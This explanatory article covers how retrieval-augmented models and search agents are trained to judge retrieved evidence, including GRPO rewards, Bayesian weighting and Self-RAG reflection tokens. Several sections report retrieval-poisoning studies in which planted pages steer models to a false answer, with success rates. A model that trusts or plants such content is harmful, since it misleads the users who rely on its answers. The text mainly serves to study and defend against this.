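# Training language models to assess retrieved evidence: reflection tokens, rationales and reinforcement-learning rewards

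## How language models answer from retrieved documents and how they are trained

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search step finds passages of text and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its input. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next token from its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Without documents, the model can answer only from what is stored in those weights, which is called its parametric knowledge, or memory. This knowledge goes out of date and has gaps, which models often fill with fluent but made-up statements.

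Search supplies newer and more specific text, but that text may be false or outdated, or someone may have planted it to produce a particular answer. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to assess what they retrieve before they answer. Most of their experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are stronger, so a result from a 7-billion-parameter model may not apply to them.

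### One question through a retrieval system

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that mostly need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One question asks in what year the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, who entered the business in 1887, according to Hearst's Wikipedia article.

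A retrieval system first needs a query, which in the simplest design is just the question. A component called the retriever then compares the query with every passage in an index. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. One neural network turns each chunk into a list of numbers, a second does the same for the query, and the chunk's score is the inner product of the two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). The retriever had been trained on questions paired with passages that contain their answers. A high score therefore means, roughly, that a passage looks like one that would answer the query, but it doesn't measure whether the passage is true.

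The system keeps the passages with the highest scores, five or ten in Lewis and colleagues' training runs and three in much of the later work. These passages are the retrieved context. In the 2020 design the model reads each passage alongside the question and the system combines the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum is over the top passages. The first factor comes from the retriever's score, so passages that match the query better get more weight. Later systems usually put all the passages into one prompt, the model's input text, and the model determines how much weight each passage gets.

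Retrieval improves accuracy a good deal. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. It answered an average of 18.1% correctly from memory alone and 30.4% with three retrieved passages. Models can still draw on memory when they are given documents. Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

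### When memory and the passage disagree

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added eight differently worded pages to the index, all falsely dating Hearst's entry into publishing to 1890, and left the true Wikipedia articles in place. A model whose weights hold Hearst's biography could answer 1887 without any documents. With three of the planted pages in its prompt, the same model is given the date 1890 three times.

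Always trusting the model's memory would work here, but it fails in other cases. One of Jin and colleagues' example questions is where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model without search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. The singer is Britney Spears, and a model with search correctly answered McComb, Mississippi.

Recent commercial models nearly always follow a retrieved document when given only one and no reason to doubt it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 simple questions, such as a wrong director's name before a question about who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Even on the third of the questions about the best-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia readership, four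 of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time.

These figures reflect more than gullibility, because a user who pastes in a sentence and then asks about it usually wants the answer in that sentence, and the prompt contained no competing source. Framing also changed the rates, although the false sentence was equally credible in every condition. When the model had first answered from memory and was then given the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. Telling the model to use its own knowledge lowered the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

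### From one search to several

The Flannery question doesn't mention Hearst, so a query built from it tends to return pages about Flannery. Many questions are like this, and a single search helps little with them. Jin and colleagues found that one round of retrieval raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 13.4% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 5.8%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-step set, it fell from 25.0% to 23.5%.

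A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. The prompt instructs the model to write any query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, a program pauses the model, runs the search, adds the top passages to the text and resumes the model. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches the search limit, which is four rounds in Jin and colleagues' set-up. The full record of one attempt, including its reasoning, queries, passages and answer, is called a trajectory.

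Yang and colleagues logged how different agents handled the Flannery question with the planted pages in the index. One agent searched for "William Flannery architect for", got three planted pages and immediately answered 1890. Another searched for "William Flannery architect" and found, among the planted pages, the real article on Flannery, which names Hearst as the person he worked for. It then searched for Hearst's biography, and then for his entry into publishing. That last search returned the Hearst article, and the agent answered 1887.

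The two agents behaved differently before either wrote an answer. An agent that stops searching treats the evidence it has as sufficient, so it can assess that evidence badly by stopping too soon.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

The first search agents followed hand-written prompts or learned by imitation, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Self-RAG, for example, learned by imitation to write special tokens that grade its evidence. Many later agents, including Search-R1, learn from rewards.

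Imitation here means supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on texts chosen as good examples. For each token in an example, the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable after the tokens before it. If the example is the three-search trajectory that ends in 1887, the model becomes more likely to write similar queries and a similar answer. The drawback is that a person or a stronger model has to write the trajectories, and Jin and colleagues point out that good ones are hard to obtain in quantity.

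In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own attempts at a question instead of on written examples. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, gives a formula that covers both this method and supervised fine-tuning. In the formula, a coefficient sets how strongly an update raises the log-probability of each token in a text. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, which lowers the log-probability.

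An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The usual one is exact match, a measure that goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a large set of reading-comprehension questions. A program converts the model's answer and the reference answers to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The score is 1 if the model's answer is then identical to any reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

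On the Flannery question, "1887" and "1887." with a full stop both score 1. "1890" scores 0, and so does "in 1887", because normalisation does not remove the preposition. The measure is also strict when applied to people. In the SQuAD test, one person's answer exactly matched another's only 77.0% of the time, mostly because someone had added or left out inessential words. The measure is attractive because it takes almost no compute and needs no second model as a judge.

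### The GRPO advantage

A reward of 0 or 1 does not settle how hard to push the weights. A correct answer is more informative on a question the model usually gets wrong than on one it always gets right. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, deals with this by having the model attempt the same question several times and comparing the attempts with one another. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the coefficient for attempt i is its advantage:

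Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the Flannery question, and two end in 1887 and six in 1890. The two correct attempts, those ending in 1887, earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct attempt then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Conventions for the standard deviation vary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, and software that divides by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

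With rewards of 0 and 1 the advantages depend only on how many of the attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success changes the model strongly, and so does a rare failure. In the first and last rows, the rewards don't change the model, because all eight attempts get the same reward. If all eight end in 1890, every reward is 0, so the mean, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are 0 too. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing 0 by 0, and every advantage comes out as 0. The advantages are also 0 if all eight attempts are correct.

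Groups in which all eight attempts score alike are common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% when p is 0.5, about 10% when p is 0.25 and about 66% when p is 0.05. *DAPO* (2025) introduces a widely used variant of GRPO that discards these groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. *DSPO* (2025) applies the same filter to search agents. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes a mathematics run in which the filter removed 60.7% of all groups.

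If planted pages mislead a model on every attempt, an outcome reward under GRPO cannot correct it, because training can make right answers more frequent only if the model already reaches them sometimes.

### What the reward leaves out

The model may have reached the answer differently in the two attempts that earned an advantage of +1.73. In one, it could have found the Hearst article and preferred it to the planted pages. In the other, it could have seen only planted pages and recalled 1887 from memory, or guessed. Exact match gives both attempts a reward of 1, so GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote in either attempt, whether it reasoned soundly or guessed.

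Ordinary training questions do little to separate the two, because they usually come with an index of plain Wikipedia text, where a model can do well by accepting the first passage that states an answer. Yang and colleagues argue that such collections never separate how often a claim appears from how good its evidence is. Labels on the passages themselves are scarce and tend to mark a passage as containing the answer, as in the data used to train Lewis and colleagues' retriever.

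The training data identify the right answer but seldom which document to believe. A model could earn full reward by learning to judge how credible a source is, or much the same reward through a simpler habit, such as ignoring the documents, accepting the first answer it finds or following a label that happens to correlate with the truth. This leaves open which of these the training produces.

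## Credibility, relevance and support: what has to be judged

One of the planted pages about Hearst gives 1890 as the year he entered publishing. The page is relevant to the question of when he did so and explicitly supports the answer 1890, but that answer is false. A model that checks only relevance or only support will miss the error.

Relevance is whether a passage is about the question. The annotation guidelines of *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) define it broadly, so that a passage on the same topic or the same people counts as relevant to a claim even if it doesn't settle the claim. Support is whether a passage, if true, backs a given answer. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) defines a set of sentences S as supporting a claim if, "supposing the contents of S were true", a reader would have more reason to believe the claim. Credibility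 is how likely the passage is to be true, given its source, its content and whatever else the reader knows.

Judging whether a page supports a claim can't reveal that the page is false, because judging support means assuming the page is true. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Decision*, a survey of how training shapes information seeking, point out that a model can detect agreement with a retrieved passage without establishing that the passage is reliable. They also list sufficiency, whether all the passages together contain enough information to answer the question, as a separate judgment.

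A reader may also reasonably find a page credible and still be wrong, for example when a planted page looks like an encyclopedia entry and the reader has nothing to check it against. A model can only use the signs available: who published the page and when, whether its content is possible, whether independent pages agree with it, and what the model remembers. The source alone provides several of these signs. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on people between presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, such as a government office, and reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about the source.

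Search researchers faced the same problem before language models were used to read search results. In *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*, Lioma and Simonsen (2017) observed that the field had many measures of how well a search engine ranks results by relevance, fewer for credibility and none for both. They proposed measures that combine the two.

### True passages that answer a different question

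A passage can also be true and on topic but fail to support the answer. Suppose someone asks how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. The correct answer is 123. A page that gives 108 for 2023 is accurate, but it doesn't answer the question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, put pages like this into the search results of several agents. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent with about 30 billion parameters, answered 108, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct 2024 figure, 123.

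To build the test, the researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had a language model change one constraint in each, such as a date range or the attribute requested, so that the correct answer changed too. After a verification step, they wrote ten synthetic pages answering each altered question. The agent received the ten pages most similar to its query, drawn from both the synthetic pages and the ordinary search results, and still had to answer the original question.

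Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 model-benchmark pairs. The largest loss was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench benchmark, where accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0%. The agent gave the neighbouring question's answer in 27.0% of those runs. In six of the 12 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the loss lies above zero, in five it includes zero, and Gemini 3 Flash improved on BrowseComp+ from 43.0% to 52.3%. A true page about a neighbouring question can provide a useful clue. On one question about a video game's protagonist, the planted page named the game, and Gemini worked out the character from there.

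Some of the pages may have been false. Three annotators checked 40 of the altered questions and found that the new answer was wrong for the original question in all 40, but they could verify it as correct for the altered question in only 34. The synthetic pages also repeated their answer in several places, which probably made a model more likely to accept it than an answer from an ordinary page.

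Filtering out unreliable sources would do little here because the evidence is mostly accurate, so the remedy has to be a closer check of what it supports. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it, the model adopted neighbouring answers less often, with the rate falling from 20.7% to 14.3%. Its accuracy with the planted pages rose only slightly, from 52.0% to 53.7%.

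When agents reuse notes from earlier tasks, near misses also seem to be the harmful ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026), the notes that turned right answers into wrong ones mostly shared some words with the new question. Notes with almost no overlap had little influence, and notes with very high overlap usually came from a task much like the new one.

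### How far one document should move an answer

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging credibility. Suppose a model's memory assigns answer A a probability of 0.70 and each of ten rivals 0.03. The model then retrieves one document, which gives B, one of the rivals, as the answer. Let r be the probability that a document of this kind is right, and suppose that a false document is equally likely to give any of the ten wrong answers.

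If B is the correct answer, the document names B with probability r. If another answer is correct, the document names B only if it is false and happens to land on B, which has probability (1 − r)/10. Therefore:

P(B | document names B) = 0.03 × r / [0.03 × r + 0.97 × (1 − r)/10]

With r = 0.9, the numerator is 0.027 and the denominator is 0.027 + 0.0097 = 0.0367, so B rises from 0.03 to about 0.74. With r = 0.5, B reaches only about 0.24 and A remains higher at 0.55.

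| Reliability of the document (r) | B | A | Other nine answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 1/11 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

In the top row the model fully trusts the document, which *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) describes as assuming a source with reliability one. In the bottom row the document is no better than a random pick among 11 answers, so reading it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two leading answers tie at r = 0.7, the probability that memory gave to A. More generally, if the other answers are equally likely and the document's errors are spread evenly, the model should favor the document's answer when r is higher than the probability memory gave to its own top answer, provided that probability is accurate. On an unfamiliar question, where all 11 answers start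 at 1/11, the probability of B after reading is exactly r, so the model's belief should depend entirely on how credible the document is.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If false documents always name B, because B is a common misconception or because someone planted it, then a document with r = 0.9 lifts B only to 0.22 and leaves A at 0.56. The weight of agreement between documents depends on whether they are independent. Three independent documents with r = 0.5 that all name B would raise it to 0.97, because their errors would rarely coincide, but three copies of one such document count as only one, so B stays at 0.24. The eight differently worded pages about Hearst are copies in this sense.

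Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, write the general rule for a conflict as a sum:

log odds that the document is right and memory wrong = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

The prior odds reflect how often the document and the model's memory are each right when they conflict in a given deployment, so they can't be estimated from a single question. An index of encyclopedia articles would need different prior odds from the open web. The evidence ratio compares the probability of the observed signs if the document is right with their probability if memory is right. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and abstention 0, the best rule is to answer only when the leading candidate's probability exceeds one half. In the example above, the model should therefore abstain when r is between about 0.59 and 0.76.

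The size of the disagreement between a model and its context does not help determine which is right. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model more strongly towards the context when the context changes its next-token probabilities more. On wrong contexts, the push averaged 0.375 when Llama-3.1-8B's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error.

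### Four policies and four cases

A trained model might follow any of four policies, which give the same answers to many questions. It could always follow the document, always follow memory, follow the document unless it contradicts memory, or decide based on signs of the document's reliability. The table compares these policies on true and false documents, for familiar questions, where the model has a firm answer in memory, and unfamiliar ones, where it doesn't. A true document on a familiar question takes two rows because a firm answer can still be wrong or outdated. The last column assumes that the signs of reliability are clear enough to use.

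| Case | Follow the document | Follow memory | Reject what contradicts memory | Read signs of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True document, familiar question, memory right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| True document, familiar question, memory wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| False document, familiar question, memory right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| True document, unfamiliar question | Right | Usually wrong | Right | Right |
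| False document, unfamiliar question | Wrong | Usually wrong | Wrong | Abstains or searches again |

In three of the five rows, a model that rejects whatever contradicts its memory gets the same results as one that looks for signs of reliability. The two policies give different results only when a true document corrects the model's memory or when a false document addresses an unfamiliar question. Many experiments plant a false statement about a fact the model can recall, and a model can pass such a test without assessing the document. A model that believes every document would pass a test made only of true corrections, so such a test also needs false documents on familiar questions.

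A model's handling of false documents is hardest to score on questions it can't answer on its own. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's accuracy without documents as the upper limit on its accuracy with false ones, on the grounds that a false document can't help with a question the model couldn't answer anyway. Exact match counts only right answers, so it gives no credit for spotting a false document on such a question. The test has to give credit for abstaining or for lower confidence.

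The best fixed policy depends on how often documents are right. Suppose a model's memory is right on 70% of questions, and answers are scored +1 or −1 as above. Always following memory scores 0.4 on average, regardless of the documents. Always following the document scores 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and 0 when half are. Pham Van and Tran prove that every fixed policy's score is a linear function of the share of right documents, while the best attainable score is a convex function that no fixed policy exceeds. They also tested 13 existing methods on a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the supplied facts. Each method did well with either right facts or wrong ones, but not both.

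### What models do without special training

Factual mistakes written by real people mislead models not trained to weigh evidence, much as invented test sentences do. Huang and colleagues collected Reddit posts containing factual mistakes and wrote four-option questions that a reader who believed the posts would answer wrongly. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 84.1% of the questions correctly with no post and 12.5% with the mistaken post in its prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing.

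Instructions made a large difference here too. The smaller GPT-4o mini also scored 12.5% with the mistaken posts. It scored 79.0% when the prompt included a warning that the context might be wrong and an instruction to use its own judgment, and the post came after the question. Accuracy with correct contexts fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 91.5%.

Pham Van and Tran found something similar with newer open models. When given wrong contexts for questions they could answer correctly without any context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. Llama mostly abstained in these cases and repeated a wrong answer in about a fifth of them. When the models first wrote what they could recall as separate notes, and small trained components graded those notes, accuracy rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.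 On a set of legal questions where Qwen's memory was wrong 60% of the time, the notes system did worse than the plain model.

When models resist false documents, they do so mostly on familiar facts, which fits a policy of rejecting whatever contradicts what they remember. After committing to an answer in Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false one on 95.3% of questions about the most obscure third of subjects and on 71.7% of those about the best known. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered facts in passages by increasing amounts. For example, they changed the date of a census of an Iranian village from 2006 to 1966 or, at the extreme, 2106. When the model recalled a fact reliably, it soon began to reject the altered passages as the error grew. When it recalled a fact rarely or never, it accepted even the most extreme alterations more than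 70% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about the village can still doubt a census from 2106, so a model that checked the content for signs of reliability should have rejected at least some of these passages.

Schuster and colleagues ruled out the influence of memorised facts by asking 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, about fictional people, buildings and events. Each prompt held two tables that disagreed on one attribute. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and all of them favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The models were at least responding to presumed credibility, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the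 preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. Because the facts were fictional, the study cannot show whether the preference leads to truer answers. Separating the effect of a source's label from the quality of its evidence requires tests that swap the labels.

The same models seldom abstained when they should have. Two unsourced tables about a fictional person provide no basis for choosing between them, yet Qwen2.5-7B assigned the option "Can't be answered" an average probability of 2.0%, and OLMo-2-32B assigned it 0.2%. Qwen2.5-32B did much better, at 59.4%.

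A model's stated confidence is only partly reliable. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, reported higher confidence when evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, as they should. But on school mathematics problems, conflicting evidence lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 7.8% to 2.3% and raised its stated confidence from 0.74 to 0.93.

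Features of a prompt unrelated to truth can affect a model's answer as much as any sign of reliability. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as a statement that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models answered from memory more often overall, but rewording the question alone changed how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, a small older model, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. Unrelated text had no consistent effect in other model families, but a fluent passage elaborating the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it.

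Some of these results would not count as errors under a different task. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) keeps the conflicting facts the same and changes what the model has to do with them. For example, if the model's own answer is that a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a passage attributing them to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party is an implausible one. If the task is to report what the second passage claims, the model should answer with the dance party. If the task is to answer from its own knowledge, it should ignore the passage, and if the task is to combine the two, it should report both views and explain the conflict.

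GPT-5.2 had trouble both ignoring a passage and relying on it alone. On questions it was meant to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. It was therefore sensitive to how believable the content was, which is part of judging credibility. On questions it was meant to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than when the two agreed.

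The same confusion affects models that grade other models' answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the task is to answer from a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, marked a faithful answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Over 50 graded answers, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators.

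## Self-reflection tokens

Self-RAG is a method of training a language model to grade retrieved passages, and its own sentences, by writing special vocabulary items called reflection tokens. In *SELF-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied it to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model. They wanted to fix two faults of ordinary retrieval: systems fetched the same number of passages whether or not the task needed any, and models often wrote sentences that the passages didn't support. Their framing of the problem did not include false passages.

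The method uses four kinds of token:

| Kind | Values | What the token records |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | yes, no, continue | Whether the next sentence needs a search, needs none, or can use the passage already found |
| Relevant | relevant, irrelevant | Whether the passage gives useful information for the task |
| Supported | fully, partially, no support or contradictory | How much of the sentence the passage backs |
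| Useful | 1 to 5 | How helpful the response looks to the person who asked |

A passage must do more than share the question's topic to be labelled relevant. In one of the examples that Asai and colleagues wrote for their labeller, the question is about the minimum age for the US House of Representatives, but the passage gives the minimum age for the Senate, so the correct label is "irrelevant". The relevance token can therefore, in principle, flag an accurate passage that answers a related but different question, though it sometimes fails. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG found a passage about Sam Harris's essay *Lying*, answered "Sam Harris", and graded the passage relevant and the answer fully supported.

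The support token flags sentences that depart from their source. In a short biography of the banker Rory Tapner, the model wrote that he had run the bank Coutts since 2010. The passage said he stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its sentence as contradictory.

### How the model learns the tokens

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, labeled samples from existing collections of instructions and responses. The number of labels of each kind ranged from about 3,800 for usefulness to about 19,300 for relevance. The researchers checked 20 labels of each kind and agreed with 95% of those for retrieval and relevance, 90% for support and 80% for usefulness.

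Labeling the whole training set with GPT-4 would have been expensive, so they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate GPT-4's labels. On held-out examples, this model, called the critic, matched GPT-4 93.8% of the time for retrieval, 93.5% for support, 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness.

The critic then annotated 145,619 instruction-response pairs. Where it predicted that a search would help, the retriever searched with the instruction and the full response as its query. The critic graded the passages found for each sentence of the response. A program then inserted the highest-ranked passage that was relevant and at least partly supported the sentence, together with its tokens. If no passage qualified, the program inserted a random one with its poor grades.

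One of the resulting texts starts with the question of when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. It continues with a token calling for retrieval, a passage about the season, a token marking the passage as relevant, the answer "October 23, 2016", a token marking the answer as fully supported, and a usefulness score of 5.

The generator, the model that will answer users, learns from these texts through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It is trained to predict both the response and the reflection tokens. The training loss excludes the retrieved passages, so the model doesn't learn to write them. After training, it produces the grades itself and no longer needs the critic.

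The responses existed before any search, and the program picked passages to fit them. The generator learned to write each response as given, and no token marked a supporting passage as false, so the generator had little chance to learn that a supporting passage can mislead.

### The decoding score

When the generator answers a question, it first estimates whether to search. The system retrieves if the probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, exceeds a threshold. Asai and colleagues set this at 0.2 for most tasks to encourage frequent searching. The generator then drafts the next sentence separately with each passage, and the system scores every draft:

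score = p(sentence | task, passage, text so far) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

The last three terms come from the probabilities that the generator assigns to the values of each token, scaled to sum to 1 within each kind:

relevance = P(relevant)

support = P(fully) + 0.5 × P(partially)

usefulness = −1 × P(1) − 0.5 × P(2) + 0 × P(3) + 0.5 × P(4) + 1 × P(5)

Suppose the question is in what year Hearst entered publishing, and the retriever returns two passages. One is Hearst's Wikipedia article, from which the model drafts "1887". The other is the article on his architect, William Flannery, which gives no date, so the model guesses "1895". With invented but plausible probabilities, the scores are:

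| Term | Hearst article, "1887" | Flannery article, "1895" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Support | 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Usefulness, times 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 |
| Score | 2.675 | 1.175 |

The usefulness terms are equal because both drafts look like complete answers. The draft from the Hearst article scores higher mainly because of its support term. For longer responses, the system keeps the two best drafts at each sentence, continues from both and returns the highest-scoring result.

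A user can change the weights without retraining the model. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, a higher weight on support made citations more precise and the writing less fluent. A stricter setting discards every draft the model grades as unsupported.

### The original results

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with models available in 2023. For the two question-answering sets below, PopQA and TriviaQA, they counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer, which is a looser rule than exact match.

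| System | PopQA (rare subjects) | TriviaQA | PubHealth (health claims) | ARC-Challenge (science exams) | ASQA citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no retrieval | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 | – |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training responses without tokens, with retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
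| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

The third row is the most informative comparison, because that model was trained on the same responses. Self-RAG 7B beat it by 1.5 to 9.1 points on the first four sets. The gap was much larger for citation precision, which measures how often a cited passage supports the claim. That fits what the support token was designed to teach. Self-RAG did less well on the correctness of its ASQA answers, where the 13B version scored 31.7, below the 34.8 scored by Alpaca 13B, an older instruction-trained model with retrieval.

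Self-RAG differs from the third-row model in that it was trained with passages as well as tokens and chooses among several drafts. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers trained smaller versions on 50,000 examples. A version that always saw the top passage in training, but no tokens, did much worse than the full method. Using only the top-ranked passage at test time caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support grade from the decoding score hurt ASQA. The grades were evidently useful for choosing among ordinary Wikipedia passages.

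Self-RAG also relied on its retrieved passages far more than other models. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of its correct answers were absent from the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models. It therefore came close to always following the document.

### Planted pages and the top grade

The retriever might also return one of the planted pages that give the year as 1890. The page answers the question directly, so the model might give the draft "1890" a probability of 0.70, a relevance of 0.95, a support of 0.95 and the same usefulness as before. The score is then 0.70 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.375 = 2.975, which is higher than the true article's 2.675. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the planted page scores at least as well on every term.

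The labels inevitably allowed this, because GPT-4's instructions for the support token were "to not use any external information/knowledge" when judging whether the output was true. The definition of usefulness also excludes factual accuracy. The model's memory can still affect the first term if the model assigns "1890" a low probability, but none of the tokens records that.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested Self-RAG against planted documents. The researchers put five false texts into the index for each target question, had the system retrieve five passages, and counted how often it gave the planted answer. They ran the same test on a standard retrieval system and on CRAG, which uses a separate small model to assess passage quality. The last column comes from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the attack on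 a standard system with GPT-4o mini and its own 100 questions per set.

| Questions | Standard system | Self-RAG | CRAG | Standard system with GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 77% | 78% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 87% | 76% | 81% |
| MS MARCO (search queries) | 91% | 73% | 74% | 81% |

Self-RAG gave the planted answer less often than the first standard system, but the difference can't be attributed to its tokens because the two systems used different language models. GPT-4o mini, which has no reflection tokens, gave the planted answer at similar rates to Self-RAG. *PoisonedRAG* attributes the high rates for Self-RAG and CRAG to the planted texts' relevance to the questions, which both methods select for.

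The test was also severe. Planted texts made up 89% to 100% of what the systems retrieved, so Self-RAG rarely had a true passage to choose. It could have resisted the planted texts only by answering from memory or abstaining. The results therefore show that its grades don't stop it from accepting false text, but not how often it would choose a planted passage over a true one.

Ordinary systems are harder to mislead when the index contains more correct passages. In the 2025 benchmark, adding correct passages to the Natural Questions index cut GPT-4o mini's rate of planted answers from 62% to 11%, and adding more cut it to 3%. The rate fell partly because the retriever returned fewer planted texts. Systems that skipped unnecessary searches were also harder to mislead. Self-RAG's retrieve token could offer the same protection on questions the model can answer from memory, but the low threshold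 in the original experiments made unnecessary searches more likely.

### Labels for a credibility token

The training procedure would allow a fifth kind of token, for credibility, but the labels would be hard to produce. GPT-4 could grade relevance and support from the question, passage and response alone, whereas judging credibility requires outside knowledge.

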